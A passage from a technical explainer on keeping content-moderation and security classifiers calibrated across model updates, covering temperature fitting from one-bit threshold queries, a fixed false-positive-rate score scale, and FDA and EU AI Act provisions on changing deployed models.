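Their best method added a correction called tracking. If 85% of past cases with a forecast between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, the next forecast in that range becomes 0.85. Bins this wide would be unsuitable for the chat service's lower threshold, because every message between 0 and 0.1 would get the same probability, perhaps 0.02, and the service would allow them all. The service would need much narrower bins around 0.05.

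Online updates also need a steady supply of labels, including for unflagged messages. The method can make the slope negative if recent labels contradict the scores, so a run of wrong labels could reverse the classifier's predictions. In one simulation, reversing the predictions was correct and raised accuracy from 24% to 88%, but a moderation team should probably investigate before accepting a negative slope.

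### Recalibrating a model that hides its scores

After an update, the new model may return only "safe" or "unsafe", with no probability. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that a service can still fit a temperature if it can query whether the model's hidden score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Some language-model services let developers add a constant to the logit of a particular word. If the model can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and always picks the more likely word, adding 2.94 to the logit of "unsafe" makes it answer "unsafe" whenever the unadjusted probability of that word is at least 0.05. For a threshold t, the constant is −logit(t).

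Each labelled message needs one such question, with t drawn at random from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. Write b = 1 if the score is at least t and 0 otherwise, y = 1 if the message is harmful and 0 otherwise, and c = 1 if t is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For β = 1/T, the estimated log loss for the message is

ln 2 + πβ(sigmoid(β logit(t)) − y)(b − c) / √(t(1 − t))

An answer changes this estimate only if the score is more extreme than the threshold t. A single estimate is very rough and can be negative, but the average over all possible thresholds is exactly the log loss used in ordinary temperature scaling. The team then picks the β with the lowest total, without querying the model again.

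Plaud and colleagues tested this method on four open language models with 1,024 calibration questions. On average, it gave over 98% of the improvement that temperature scaling gives with full access to the probabilities. Reconstructing each hidden score gave a similar result with five or six queries per question.

Measuring calibration error this way is much less efficient. At the proven rates, cutting the squared error of the estimate by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as much data with visible scores and about 316 times as much with one-bit answers. Plaud and colleagues also haven't proved that the fitted temperature approaches the right value as the amount of data grows.

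Once the temperature is known, the service can apply calibrated thresholds without access to the probabilities. With a temperature of 2, it adds 5.89 to the logit for "unsafe" to check whether a message should go to review. If the answer is "unsafe", a second call subtracts 4.39 instead to check whether to block the message.

### Scores with a fixed false-positive rate

Cisco has taken a different approach to model updates. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes security classifiers that need frequent retraining because attacks change quickly. Each retraining moves the scores and breaks the thresholds that customers have set. Berlin's method gives every release the same scale, on which a score stands for a false-positive rate instead of a probability of harm:

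| Published score | Intended false-positive rate | Rate on separate test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% | not measured |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% | not measured |

Between these points, the scale is linear in the logarithm of the rate, so a published score of 0.40 corresponds to a rate of about 0.32%. A customer could log everything scoring above 0.10, alert someone above 0.30 and block above 0.50, then keep those settings through later releases.

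Each release gets its own map, fitted only on harmless cases:

1. Score the harmless cases with the new model and sort them.
2. Assign a false-positive rate to each score. For the k-th highest of n scores, the rate is (k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365).
3. Join these points into a curve that gives the raw score for any false-positive rate.
4. Read the curve at about 10,000 rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and look up the published score for each.
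5. Fit a second curve from raw scores to published scores, and ship it with the model.

The formula in step 2 corrects a small bias. A threshold set at the k-th highest of n scores flags slightly fewer than k/n of new harmless cases on average. With 50,000 cases and a target of 0.1%, the correction is only 0.6%, while sampling noise is about 28%, so more data would help far more than a better formula. Berlin recommends 4/(r²p) harmless cases to measure a rate p to within a relative error r. For a rate of 0.1% and a relative error of 25%, that is 64,000 cases, slightly more than in the table above because Berlin rounds 1.96 up to 2. The shipped file stayed under 200 KB even with ten million calibration cases.

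The test used a logistic regression on a public set of credit card transactions, with 59,706 harmless transactions for fitting the map and another 139,315 for checking it. The rates were very close to their targets, partly by luck, since chance alone would typically produce a relative error of about 15% at the 0.1% target and the observed relative error was 0.5%. The 0.01% result rests on 13 transactions, with a 95% interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin also reports that 24 harmless transactions in the fitting set shared the highest score, which would rule out any rate between 0 and 0.04% on that set. This is inconsistent with the 0.01% result and is a reason for some caution about the lowest rates.

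Berlin didn't test the method on successive releases. The method should keep false-positive rates stable because each release gets a new calibration map, but only if harmless traffic stays similar and the calibration cases are harmless. If a team used 64,000 unlabelled messages and 0.05% of them were harmful, up to 32 of the 64 messages above the 0.1% threshold could be harmful. With all 32 above the threshold, the real false-positive rate would be about half of what the scale indicates.

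The probability that a flagged case is harmful still depends on prevalence and can change with every release. The fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at a published score of 0.50. At that detection rate, 29% of flags would be correct if 0.05% of cases were harmful. If the next release caught only half of the harmful cases, that share would fall to 20%, even with the same threshold and false-positive rate.

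A team therefore can't put a published score into the cost formula. The scale suits a company whose customers set their own thresholds and mainly worry about false alarms. A service that needs expected costs can also fit a Platt map for each release, using labelled harmful messages, and store its output alongside the published score.

### What regulators require

Under guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes before they happen. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, although some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says the plan should contain the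 planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025). A Federal Register notice of the same title (2024) announced an earlier final version. The guidance's recommendations are not binding. Manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria, and the guidance sets no limit on calibration error. A plan could, for example, provide for refitting the intercept every year, with a minimum number of cases and a test that the new map must pass.

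Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention calibration, so a provider could apparently comply by reporting a measure such as AUROC, which can stay the same even if every probability becomes wrong.

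Article 15 doesn't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law (dated 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems that were due to start in August 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary chat filter probably falls into neither group.

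The Act also has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning after release doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment. A provider that expects to refit its calibration map automatically therefore has good reason to describe the refitting procedure at that assessment.
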